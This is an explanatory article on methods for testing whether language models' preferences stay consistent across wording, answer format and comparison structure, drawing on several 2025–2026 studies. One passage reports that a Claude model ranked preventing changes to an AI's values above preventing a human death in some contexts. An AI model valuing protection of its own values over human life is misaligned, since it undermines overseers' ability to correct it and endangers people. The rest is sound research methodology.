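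Next, a tester can check how the model interprets each version of the disease problem by asking, after each one, how many people die under the first programme. If the model answers 400 both times, it can at least work out that the outcomes are the same. If it answers after the gain version that the text doesn't specify the number, the two wordings are different questions for that model. This check is imperfect because a model may work out the number when asked but ignore it when choosing.

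The tester can then add the missing facts and see whether the gap closes. Adding "and 400 will die" to the gain version supplies the missing fact but also mixes the two frames, so either change could have narrowed the gap. Writing "exactly 200 of the 600 people will survive" supplies the fact without mentioning deaths. If the gap disappears with "exactly", the model had probably interpreted the original versions as describing different outcomes. A gap that remains is much better evidence of a framing effect than the original gap.

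The test also needs several paraphrases within each frame. If two gain wordings produce results 40 points apart, a 40-point difference between one gain wording and one loss wording is not good evidence of a framing effect.

Finally, the tester needs a standard for calling two wordings equivalent in practice, because a difference that is not statistically significant may only mean that the sample was small. Chandramouli and Gernand required the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −10 and +10 percentage points. With 120 calls per wording and answers split evenly, that interval extends nearly 13 points on either side of the estimate, so even two identical prompts would fail. Identical prompts would need about 190 calls per wording to have any chance of passing, and about 525 to have an 80% chance.

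### Stable order, unstable size

In the reproduction with GPT-4o, rewording changed the exchange rates but not the order of the groups. In both versions, Nigerian lives ranked above Japanese lives, which ranked above American lives, and Muslim lives ranked above atheist lives, which ranked above Christian lives. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found a similar pattern across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings of all 50 outcomes.

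As with relabelled options, a high overall correlation can hide changes among close outcomes. Among the outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts was 0.71 on average and 0.42 for Qwen3 30B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts. A tester should therefore report correlations within each subject as well as for the whole list.

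Exchange rates are easier to compare as logarithms, because a rate of 1 becomes zero and swapping the two groups only changes the sign. If rewording had only made GPT-4o more sensitive to the number of lives, every logarithm should have shrunk by the same proportion. The logarithm for Christian and atheist lives shrank to about 18% of its original size, while the one for atheist and Muslim lives shrank to about 56%. Unless noise explains the difference, no single correction would convert the old rates into the new ones.

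The order of the groups also predicts a choice only when the numbers are equal. Suppose GPT-4o has to choose between saving three Christians and saving one atheist. At a rate of 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life, it would save the atheist, and at a rate of 1.4 it would save the three Christians. The atheist group ranks higher at both rates, but the order of the two outcomes reverses. Anyone who claims that a ranking survived rewording should therefore specify whether it ranks groups or outcomes, and a tester who wants to predict choices should include unequal numbers near the point where the model switches.

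## Comparing choices with prices and free answers

A tester can also keep the outcomes and their descriptions the same but ask for a different kind of answer. If a language model prefers a car to $3,000, it should choose the car over the money, price the car above $3,000, and name the car when it answers in its own words. This also tests procedure invariance, and people have failed one version of the test for more than 50 years.

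### Preference reversal in people

Suppose a safer bet has an 80% chance of paying $10 and a riskier one has a 20% chance of paying $40, so each pays $8 on average. In 1971, Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein reported that many people choose the safer bet from a pair like this but ask a higher price for the riskier one, a pattern called a preference reversal. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Few people chose the riskier bet and priced the safer one higher.

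Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in Las Vegas. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to remove it by controlling for explanations such as hypothetical payoffs, but their participants still reversed their preferences.

A preference reversal can cost money. Suppose a software agent chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, but prices the safer bet at $7 and the riskier one at $9, and will buy or sell at those prices. A trader can sell the agent the riskier bet for $9, take it back in exchange for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet for $7. The agent then holds neither bet and has lost $2.

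The reversal could come from the choices or from the prices. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished these explanations by adding a sure sum between the two prices. With prices of $7 and $9, for example, the participant would also choose between each bet and $8. The table shows the four possible results for someone who chose the safer bet over the riskier one, and how often each occurred among the reversals the researchers analysed.

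| Riskier bet or $8? | Safer bet or $8? | Explanation | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier bet | $8 | The choices form a cycle | 10% |
| $8 | $8 | The price of the riskier bet was too high | 66% |
| Riskier bet | Safer bet | The price of the safer bet was too low | 6% |
| $8 | Safer bet | Both prices were wrong | 18% |

In nine out of ten cases, the choices were consistent with each other but the prices were inconsistent with them. The usual mistake was to overprice the riskier bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed this to scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to information in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so the $40 prize influences it more than the 20% chance of winning. In a related study that year, Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky found fewer reversals when the prizes were not money.

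Not everyone accepts that prices are the main cause. A later experiment on payments due at different times found about as many reversals as Tversky and his colleagues had, but many more of the participants' choices formed cycles. Participants also priced both options above the values their choices implied.

### The same test with four models

A preregistered experiment of May 2026 applied the test to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each model chose between two bets in each of 28 pairs and, in separate stateless calls, set a selling price for each bet. In some pairs the average payoffs were nearly equal, and in others one bet had a modest advantage. The experimenter added eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better. Each model answered every question ten times in each of three prompt formats, at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a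 total of 25,920 calls across the four models.

Let c be the share of calls in which the model chooses the safer bet. Let v be the probability that its price for the safer bet is higher than its price for the riskier one, counting a tie as half. Then

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, the inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The first term covers the human pattern, in which the model chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher. The second term covers the opposite pattern, in which it chooses the riskier bet but prices the safer one higher.

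This formula pairs choices with prices at random because they come from separate calls. A different pairing could make the model look more consistent, but at least 45% of the pairs would still disagree, because 80% of the choices favour the safer bet and only 35% of the prices do. In general, this lower bound is |c − v|.

The table gives averages over the four models for the main prompt format, which stated probabilities as decimals.

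| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

About four-fifths of the inconsistency was in the human direction at both settings. The inconsistency fell in all four models when they reasoned more, with the largest drop in Claude Opus 4.7 and the smallest in GPT-5.5. The models wrote about ten times as much visible text on average at the highest setting, but longer replies don't fully explain the improvement, because Gemini improved even though its visible replies became slightly shorter.

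Other evidence suggests that reasoning makes models more consistent about risk. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites Tak and colleagues, who tested models against the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions under which an agent's choices between lotteries maximise expected utility. They found widespread violations, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens.

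### How much of the disagreement is a reversal?

An inconsistency of 48.4% is close to the 50% or so that a model would score by answering every question at random. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. The rate of the human pattern minus the rate of the opposite pattern equals c − v, the amount by which choices favour the safer bet more than prices do. This difference averaged 29 percentage points at the lowest reasoning setting and 20 at the highest, so more reasoning removed about a third of the systematic difference.

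The lower bound is less reliable than its name suggests, because it applies to the answers collected and not to the model's underlying probabilities. With ten choices and ten prices per bet, chance alone can produce an apparent gap of about 16 points on a pair where the model has no leaning either way. The lower bound ignores the sign of each gap, so these errors don't cancel when averaged over pairs, as they do in the average of c − v. For a single model and reasoning setting, averaging c − v over 28 pairs reduces the error from repeated sampling to about 4 points.

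Choices and prices can differ systematically even when the model's underlying ranking stays the same. Suppose a model has a fixed preference for the safer bet. It chooses that bet 92% of the time, but its prices are noisier and favour it only 73% of the time. Its choices and prices would disagree 31% of the time, with 25% in the human direction and 6% in the other, almost exactly the published averages for the highest setting. The lower bound would be 19%, below the published 27.1%, so the real pairs must have varied more than this example allows. But the averages don't show for how many pairs a model usually chose one bet and usually priced the other higher.

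Ties cause a similar problem. A model that prices both bets in the earlier example at $8 and always chooses the safer one has not contradicted itself, but the formula gives it an inconsistency of 50%, all in the human direction. The experiment counted prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, and it included pairs with nearly equal average payoffs. A model that priced bets by their average payoff could therefore have scored badly on those pairs even if it was indifferent between the bets. A tester should report ties separately and count the pairs in which most choices favour one bet and most prices strictly favour the other.

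The models were rarely inconsistent on the eight pairs where one bet was plainly better, so they could compare and price simple gambles. But this check cannot show that choices and prices came from one ranking. If one bet has both the larger prize and the better odds, a model that chose by the odds and priced by the prize would still be consistent.

Scale compatibility is one explanation for the remaining gap. Another is that the model calculates the average payoff when it sets a price but favours the safer bet when it gives advice, perhaps because cautious advice is usually welcome. The model might also have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal. To test for scale compatibility, a tester could replace the cash prizes with goods, such as nights in a hotel, and see whether the gap shrinks. If the model prices bets by average payoff, its prices should track that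 figure closely, which a tester can check from the existing answers.

The sure-sum method from 1990 would also work for models. If a model gives a price of $9 for the riskier bet but chooses $8 over the bet, its stated price is inconsistent with its choice. A tester who needs prices that agree with choices can find them by bisection, as with the car and the money, instead of asking for them.

### Do the prices agree with one another?

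The prices a model gives can also be inconsistent with each other. Ford and colleagues tested this for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, using descriptions of what a customer wants, such as a low fare or a short trip. The models estimated the customer's preferences instead of stating their own. Many shopping and planning tools use models this way, but the results are only indirect evidence of what a model itself prefers.

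The audit rests on a simple equation. An offer consists of an item x at a listed price p, and its utility to the customer is

U(x, p) = U(x) − p,

where U(x) is the most the customer would pay for the item. Suppose flight A is worth $400 to a customer and costs $360, while flight B is worth $330 and costs $220. Flight A leaves the customer $40 better off and flight B $110 better off, so B is the better offer by $70.

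Ford and colleagues asked for these numbers in two ways. For an item question, the model had to state the highest price the customer would pay for one flight. For a comparison question, it was shown both flights with their prices and had to state how much to add to B's price to make the customer indifferent. In the example, a consistent model answers $400 and $330 to the item questions and +$70 to the comparison question.

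One local test checks whether the comparison agrees with the two item prices, as it does here. The other compares both flights with an intermediate flight, M. If M is better than A by $50 and B is better than M by $20, a direct comparison of A and B should again give $70. Ford and colleagues also ran a global test, which assigns one dollar value to each item to reproduce all the answers as closely as possible, then measures the remaining error. The values can be anything, so the test does not assume a formula for how a customer values legroom or travel time.

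Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times. The questions formed nine groups, one for each combination of three subjects and three customer descriptions. The table shows how many groups failed the global test, the remaining error as a percentage of the typical listed price, and the results of checking item prices against direct comparisons.

| Model | Groups that failed | Error for flights | Error for apartments | Error for hotels | Significant disagreement | Opposite offers favoured |
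|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 9 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 9 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 9 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 of 9 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 9 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 of 9 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

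The last two columns differ greatly because most disagreements were about how much better one offer was, rather than which offer was better. A model that gives $70 in one format and $50 in the other fails the test but recommends the same flight both times. For each model, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in 1 to 6 of the 48 comparisons. GPT-5.5 and Qwen had one such case each, which could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that their recommendations changed with the question. The six cases for Claude Opus 4.8 and five for Llama are harder to attribute to chance.

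The number of failed groups is a poor guide to which model is most consistent, so a tester comparing models should also look at the size of the errors. Qwen failed the fewest groups but had the largest error for hotels. Its answers varied so much between calls that even large disagreements were often not statistically significant. For apartments with the customer who wanted low rent, Qwen's error was $67 and Claude Opus 4.8's was $28, yet only Claude failed the test.

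The large errors for hotels should also be interpreted cautiously. The hotel questions involved only three rooms, so three values had to fit 23 answers in each group, whereas the flight questions had 19 values for 38 answers. A fit with fewer free values leaves more error. The rooms also had listed prices of $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, and the equation assumes that each extra dollar matters equally. For a customer on a budget, the step from $550 to $1,000 may matter more than the step from $100 to $550. A model whose answers reflected this could fail the audit without being inconsistent.

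Despite the large errors, the two methods gave opposite preferences between hotel offers in only 1 of 72 comparisons across the six models, compared with 12 of 108 for flights and 6 of 108 for apartments. The wide price differences probably made one hotel offer so much better than the other that even a large error could not change which was preferred.

Breaking a comparison into steps caused fewer problems than changing the type of question. The direct comparison differed significantly from the sum of two steps in 6% of cases for Qwen and 69% for Claude Opus 4.8, but the differences were usually small compared with the listed prices. The differences grew as the steps became finer. In a further test on four paths, each changing only the size of an apartment or the length of a flight, GPT-OSS 120B's average error rose from 8% of the listed price with two steps to 36% with 16, and Claude Opus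 4.8's rose from 6% to 17%. If a model slightly overestimates each small step, the errors add up, so it is better to measure the value of a large difference by asking about it directly.

People also give inconsistent prices, but Ford and colleagues did not ask them the same questions. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the models are less consistent than the customers whose preferences they estimate.

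### Forced choices and free answers

Prices and choices both require the model to answer in a set form. Gambee (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, also let models reply in their own words. Gambee asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two tasks they wanted to work on, without making them do either. In one format they had to name one of the tasks. In the other they wrote freely, and another model judged which task, if any, they had picked.

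The list contained twelve tasks, including the five that Claude Opus 4 had preferred most and the five it had preferred least in an earlier evaluation by Anthropic. These ten ranged from writing a short poem about a philosophical concept to denying the Holocaust or designing a lethal virus. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". Gambee fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to the choices and set "Do nothing" to zero, so a positive score means that the model preferred the task to doing nothing.

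Every task's score had the same sign in both formats and both models, but the scores differed substantially in size. For some tasks, the two formats' uncertainty ranges did not overlap.

The stable signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because ten of the tasks came from the two ends of Claude Opus 4's ranking. The signs therefore mostly separate harmless creative or practical work from serious crimes and propaganda, a distinction that any model with ordinary safety training should make in any format. A list of everyday tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet or summarising a contract, would be a much harder test.

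The different sizes are also hard to interpret. If a model became more decisive when it wrote freely, all its Bradley–Terry scores would move away from zero even if its preferences stayed the same. Suppose two tasks score 1 and 2 in the forced format. Scores of 1.5 and 3 in free text would mean only that the answers were less noisy, while scores of 1.5 and 2 would mean that the relative value of the tasks had changed. A tester should therefore find the single factor that best converts one set of scores into the other, then report the differences that remain.

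Refusals account for part of the difference. When both tasks were harmful, the models often declined to choose in free text, and those pairs contributed nothing to the scale. The scores of harmful tasks therefore depended mostly on comparisons with harmless tasks, which the harmful tasks almost always lost. These comparisons can show that a task ranks very low but not how low, and the uncertainty ranges for harmful tasks were much wider in free text.

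The forced format gives more precise scores for harmful tasks, but that precision may be misleading. In one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to choose between denying the Holocaust and subverting schools with extremist ideology, and said it had no hidden preference between bad options. If it had to choose, the scale would record a preference even though the model may not rank the two options at all, which is called a preferential gap.

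Gambee suggests that free text may also have changed the scores by giving the models more room to reason before deciding. The comparison cannot separate this effect from that of being free to refuse, because the formats differed in both ways. A tester could separate them by running four conditions, with and without reasoning first, and with and without the option to say "neither". If the scores change mainly when the model reasons first, the forced answers probably reflected too little reasoning. If they change mainly when "neither" is available, the forced format was recording choices the model would otherwise have declined to make.

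Gambee also checked whether the scores add up. In the forced format, the models chose between sequences of two tasks, and a sequence's score generally rose with the sum of its tasks' scores. This suggests that the scores measure more than how the tasks rank. But the fit was imperfect. For Claude Haiku 4.5, "Do nothing" ranked below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If the model prefers each task to doing nothing, one would expect it to prefer two of them to doing nothing, unless it dislikes longer assignments. A tester could check for this by comparing one long task with two short ones that together require the same amount of work.

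### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic runs similar tests for its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the 2025 Claude 4 card, Claude Opus 4's strongest preference was for harmless tasks over harmful ones. It had a weaker preference for being free to write anything over carrying out a specific request, and a weak preference for easier tasks over harder ones. Neither a task's subject nor its type, such as coding or recalling facts, had a measurable effect.

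Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, used a much longer list. According to *Task Preferences*, a page of notes on the card, Anthropic compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of whether models preferred it. Claude Mythos Preview's preferences correlated more strongly with difficulty than any other tested model's. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks involving more agency, meaning complex work that the model explores on its own.

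With the longer list, most conclusions no longer depend on a handful of extreme tasks, which was a problem with Gambee's test. But the list contains 6.5 million pairs, and a tester can ask about only a small fraction of them, so the results are better evidence about kinds of task than about any particular task.

A long list also does not remove biases that affect a whole kind of task. If difficult tasks have longer or more vivid descriptions, for example, a model drawn to such descriptions will appear to like difficulty. To rule this out, a tester could match easy and difficult tasks by length, or ask which task the model would rather avoid.

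The two cards used different tasks, so their results can't be directly compared to show whether Anthropic's models have changed from preferring easy work to preferring hard work. To measure a change, a tester would have to give both models the same tasks in the same format. Gambee's results also suggest that the format matters more when testing preferences about difficulty than when testing preferences about harm. The preference for harmless work was large enough to appear in both formats, but a weak preference for easy or difficult work could disappear or reverse when the format changes.

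The April assessment also included evidence beyond the model's answers. *Section 5*, a companion page of the same notes, reports that the model's stated preferences correlated with its internal representations of emotions, which Anthropic measured with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple statistical tool that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a given concept is present. Preferences that came only from the layout of the question would be unlikely to correlate with these measurements. But the correlation could still reflect only the content of the tasks, because a description of a deadly virus may activate concepts such as fear in any model that understands it, whether or not the model would choose the task.

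Anthropic has continued to assess the welfare of its models in newer cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports few surprises in the November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. The most useful additions to such cards would be the results of the same task comparisons when the model answers in free text and when it is asked the opposite question, and the share of pairs it declined to judge.

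## Testing whether one ranking explains all the answers

A language model's answers usually remain somewhat inconsistent after a tester has balanced order, labels and wording. For example, the model might choose the money over the car, the car over the kayak and the kayak over the money. The usual interpretation is that the model has one ranking and the inconsistencies are noise. A tester can check this, because noise around a single ranking can produce only certain combinations of answers.

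### What noise can and cannot produce

In a preference cycle, each outcome beats the next more than half the time, and the last beats the first. For example, a model might pick the money over the car, the car over the kayak, and the kayak over the money, each in two-thirds of calls. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models can't produce this cycle, and neither can models with other kinds of independent noise. If each outcome has its own kind of noise, weak cycles are possible, as with nontransitive dice, but the three shares can't all exceed about 62%.

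Three rankings used equally often produce this cycle exactly:

- money, car, kayak
- car, kayak, money
- kayak, money, car

Suppose three rankings, from best to worst, are money, car, kayak; car, kayak, money; and kayak, money, car. Two of the three put the money above the car, two put the car above the kayak, and two put the kayak above the money. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent. Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in elections in 1785.

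Answers can also violate strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley–Terry requires, without forming a cycle. In the example, x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 55% of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least 90% of the time. This is the first limit in the table below. The limits for other explanations of the answers are lower.

| Explanation | x must beat z at least | In the example |
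|---|---|---|
| One ranking, equal independent noise | As often as the larger share | 90% |
| Thurstone model with unequal variances | As often as the smaller share | 55% |
| Most answers on each pair follow one ranking | Half the time | 50% |
| Any mixture of rankings | The two shares added together, minus 100% | 45% |

The Thurstone fit in *Utility Engineering* only has to meet the second limit. For example, if the standard deviation of z is five times that of x and y, the fit predicts that x beats z 68% of the time.

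The last limit holds because at most two of the statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x" can be true in any one ranking. The three shares therefore cannot add up to more than 200%. In the earlier example of a bad fit, the model chose the money over the car 75% of the time, the car over the kayak 80% and the kayak over the money 60%. These add up to 215%, so no mixture of rankings could have produced them.

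### Seven models on jokes, dilemmas and facts

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs in both orders and with four prompts. Random letters labelled the options.

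If a model usually chooses x over y and y over z, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. For every three items, the researchers measured how far the share for x over z fell short of this requirement. They compared the average shortfall with that in data simulated from a single ranking with equal noise, without assuming a particular formula for the noise. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

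The excess remained even when the order and prompt were held fixed, but its size varied a lot. The typical excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Both were statistically significant, but the second is too small to matter in practice.

Label bias is harder to rule out. In the published pseudocode, the program draws two letters for each pair of items and keeps each item's letter the same across all prompts and both orders. If a model favours "A" over "Q", the item labelled "A" has an advantage in every call for that pair. These advantages would fall at random across pairs and make an otherwise consistent ranking look inconsistent. Drawing new letters for every call, or giving each item both letters equally often, would remove the problem.

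The test also rejects only rankings with equal noise, so it doesn't directly refute the Thurstone model with unequal variances. However, no version of that model can produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

### How many rankings does a model need?

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. In their statistical model, each call first draws one of up to five rankings, some more likely than others. The answer then follows that ranking with Bradley–Terry noise, but is occasionally chosen at random. To test this, they hid all the answers on a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden answers. In most cases, the mixture of rankings did at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for populations and jokes.

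The effective number of rankings takes their weights into account:

k = exp(−Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the share of answers that come from ranking i. Two equally common rankings give k = 2. Human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three rankings with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives k = 2.57. The table compares this with the models' values of k and also lists the typical excess shortfall within a fixed prompt and order.

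| Moral dilemmas | Effective number of rankings | Excess shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 points |
| People | 2.57 | Not measured |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.9 points |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 points |

One ranking is enough to explain Gemma 4 31B's answers, and it favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The most common human ranking is similar (a correlation of 0.68), while the second most common roughly reverses it. Explaining GPT-OSS 20B's answers takes almost four rankings, more than the human data require. This is striking for a single model, since the human data pool answers from many people, who can be expected to disagree.

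But the last column does not fit the idea that more rankings mean less consistency, because Gemma 4 31B violates strong stochastic transitivity slightly more than GPT-OSS 20B does. A mixture cannot account for a cycle in which the model gives the same answer every time, because the three shares then add up to 300%. Some of Gemma's violations may be cycles of this kind, which the fit would treat as errors around one ranking.

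A large number of rankings doesn't necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values. On city populations, where there is one correct order, it took 4.86 rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. It probably made a few recurring errors about Denver. The fits also pool all four prompts, two of which gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. If the role changes the ranking, the fit will count an extra ranking.

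### Rival explanations

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate a mixture of rankings from correlated noise. Suppose a model's valuation of money varies from call to call. It will always choose $3,100 over $3,000, because the variation affects both sums equally. If it chooses $3,000 over a car half the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose $3,100 over the car every time, but it will do so only slightly more than half the time. Correlated noise can therefore violate the condition even when the model's average utilities form one ranking.

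Another possibility is that the model compares options on several dimensions. For example, it might pick the better-paid job when salaries differ by more than $5,000 and the job with shorter hours otherwise.

| Job | Salary | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 30 |
| B | $53,000 | 35 |
| C | $56,000 | 40 |

The model will choose A over B and B over C for the shorter hours, but C over A for the pay. This cycle involves no noise, and no mixture of rankings can reproduce it.

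A tester could distinguish these explanations by asking the model many times to rank three items in a single reply. If the model draws on several rankings, the replies should fall into a few recurring orders, and their frequencies should reproduce the pairwise shares. If the model follows the rule about jobs, the pairwise cycle would remain, but no set of complete rankings could match it. Correlated noise is harder to detect this way because it also produces a different ranking on each call. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for independent evidence of the separate rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

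### Can models rank seven moral principles?

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models were generally transitive, and the only violations came from versions trained for chat. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to five newer models with reasoning switched off. The models read short descriptions of two wrongful acts and chose the worse one. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. For instance, a boy setting traps for stray cats violates physical care.

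Seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers wrote out the pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders, so each model answered 12 sets. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly. A set passed the weaker test if some ranking agreed with at least half of the probability on every pair, and the stricter test if one agreed with at least 90%. In a third test, they checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce the probabilities. The last column below gives the number of cycles that the researchers list for the sets that failed the weaker test.

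| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | Mixture of rankings | Cycles among 420 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 14 |

Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the test at 50% and 8 passed at 90%. Answers chosen by coin flip would pass at 50% only 0.24% of the time, so the answers have far more structure than chance would produce.

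A pass is not always evidence of a moral ranking. Llama 4 passed in both orders at the fifth level of severity, but one ranking was nearly the reverse of the other. Sanctity came first and loyalty last in one, with the two swapped in the other. For 20 of the 21 pairs, the model favoured the same option number in both orders, so it favoured opposite descriptions. Across all models and levels, swapping the order changed the ranking or the list of cycles in 26 of 30 cases.

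Only 13 sets fitted a mixture exactly. This may still be consistent with Chawla and colleagues' results, because a mixture can predict answers better than a single ranking without reproducing them exactly. The exact test is also very strict when a model is confident. If x beats y 99% of the time, y beats z 99% and x beats z 95%, the model plainly ranks x first and z last, but the set fails because a mixture would require at least 98% for the last pair. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 each had sets that passed the 90% test but failed the exact test.

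When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the 50% test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average passed the mixture test although none of its individual sets did, which the researchers call an aggregation artifact. Averaging pulls conflicting answers towards 50%, where the limits are easier to meet. It can also produce a cycle from sets that each follow a ranking. In the researchers' example, the shares for x over y, y over z and x over z are (90%, 60%, 90%) in one set and (20%, 90%, 0%) in another. Each set follows a ranking, but their average, (55%, 75%, 45%), is a cycle.

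They also state that, for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the model's individual sets. But in their results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth level of severity in both orders. Averaging only the two orders at each level would be more useful, because it would cancel much of the position bias without mixing different descriptions. The published probabilities are enough to calculate these averages.

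### Other axioms of rational choice

Transitivity is one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choices between lotteries. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether several families of small open models satisfy all four.

| Axiom | Test | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask about a pair in both orders | The answer changes or the model calls the options incomparable |
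| Transitivity | Ask about all pairs of three options | The choices form a cycle |
| Continuity | Compare $20 with a gamble between $30 and $10 while raising the chance of $30 | The model switches more than once |
| Independence | Mix the same third option into both choices | The preference reverses |

Models that reasoned before answering did better across families and sizes. But in the continuity and independence tests, the prompt included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. Correct arithmetic is enough to pass both, so an improvement there mainly shows better arithmetic. The other two tests often didn't specify a goal, so they are more relevant to preferences, although the completeness test also counts ordinary position bias as a violation.

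The written reasoning also leaves it unclear what the models were doing. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, it went back and forth on what the user expected and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" because it cannot receive money, but then answered "B", the $30.

Economists use another test when a person divides a budget among goods. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a model spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. When the prices are reversed, it spends $10 on four apples and two loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost $8. The model passed over each basket when it was cheaper than the one it bought, which is inconsistent with any utility function that increases when the amounts of both goods increase. According to Afriat's theorem, such a function exists exactly when the purchases contain no contradiction of this kind, whether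 between two purchases or along a longer chain. An efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. It is 1 when there are none and 0.8 in this example.

Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on this index for choices about risk, time, other people and food, higher than human participants in similar experiments. The study used two goods and relatively few budgets, which makes a high score easier to get. A program that always spends half its budget on each good would score a perfect 1. Andrews also cites Wen's finding that giving models specialist roles, such as economist, substantially reduced their consistency. He recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within it.

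Rules about choices from longer lists offer a further check. Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* applies several of them to film recommendations by four small models. One is contraction consistency, which requires a model's first choice from a list to stay the same when other options are removed. A tester could apply this rule to outcomes by asking a model for the best of five, then removing one of the options it didn't choose and asking again.

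### Why *Utility Engineering* found so few cycles

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues report a rate of cycles below 1% for their largest models, though a later table implies about 2.5% for GPT-4o. In another study, 40% of the sets failed to follow one ranking. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts triples and the second counts whole sets. Each set of seven principles contains 35 triples, and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. The five models in that study had 39 cycles among 2,100 triples, or 1.9%. If cycles occurred independently in 1% of triples, 30% of such sets would still fail. A 1% rate among the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* would mean about 207,000 cycles.

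Chawla and colleagues use a stricter statistic, since strong stochastic transitivity can fail even when there is no cycle. They also tested models smaller than GPT-4o, and in *Utility Engineering* smaller models had more cycles.

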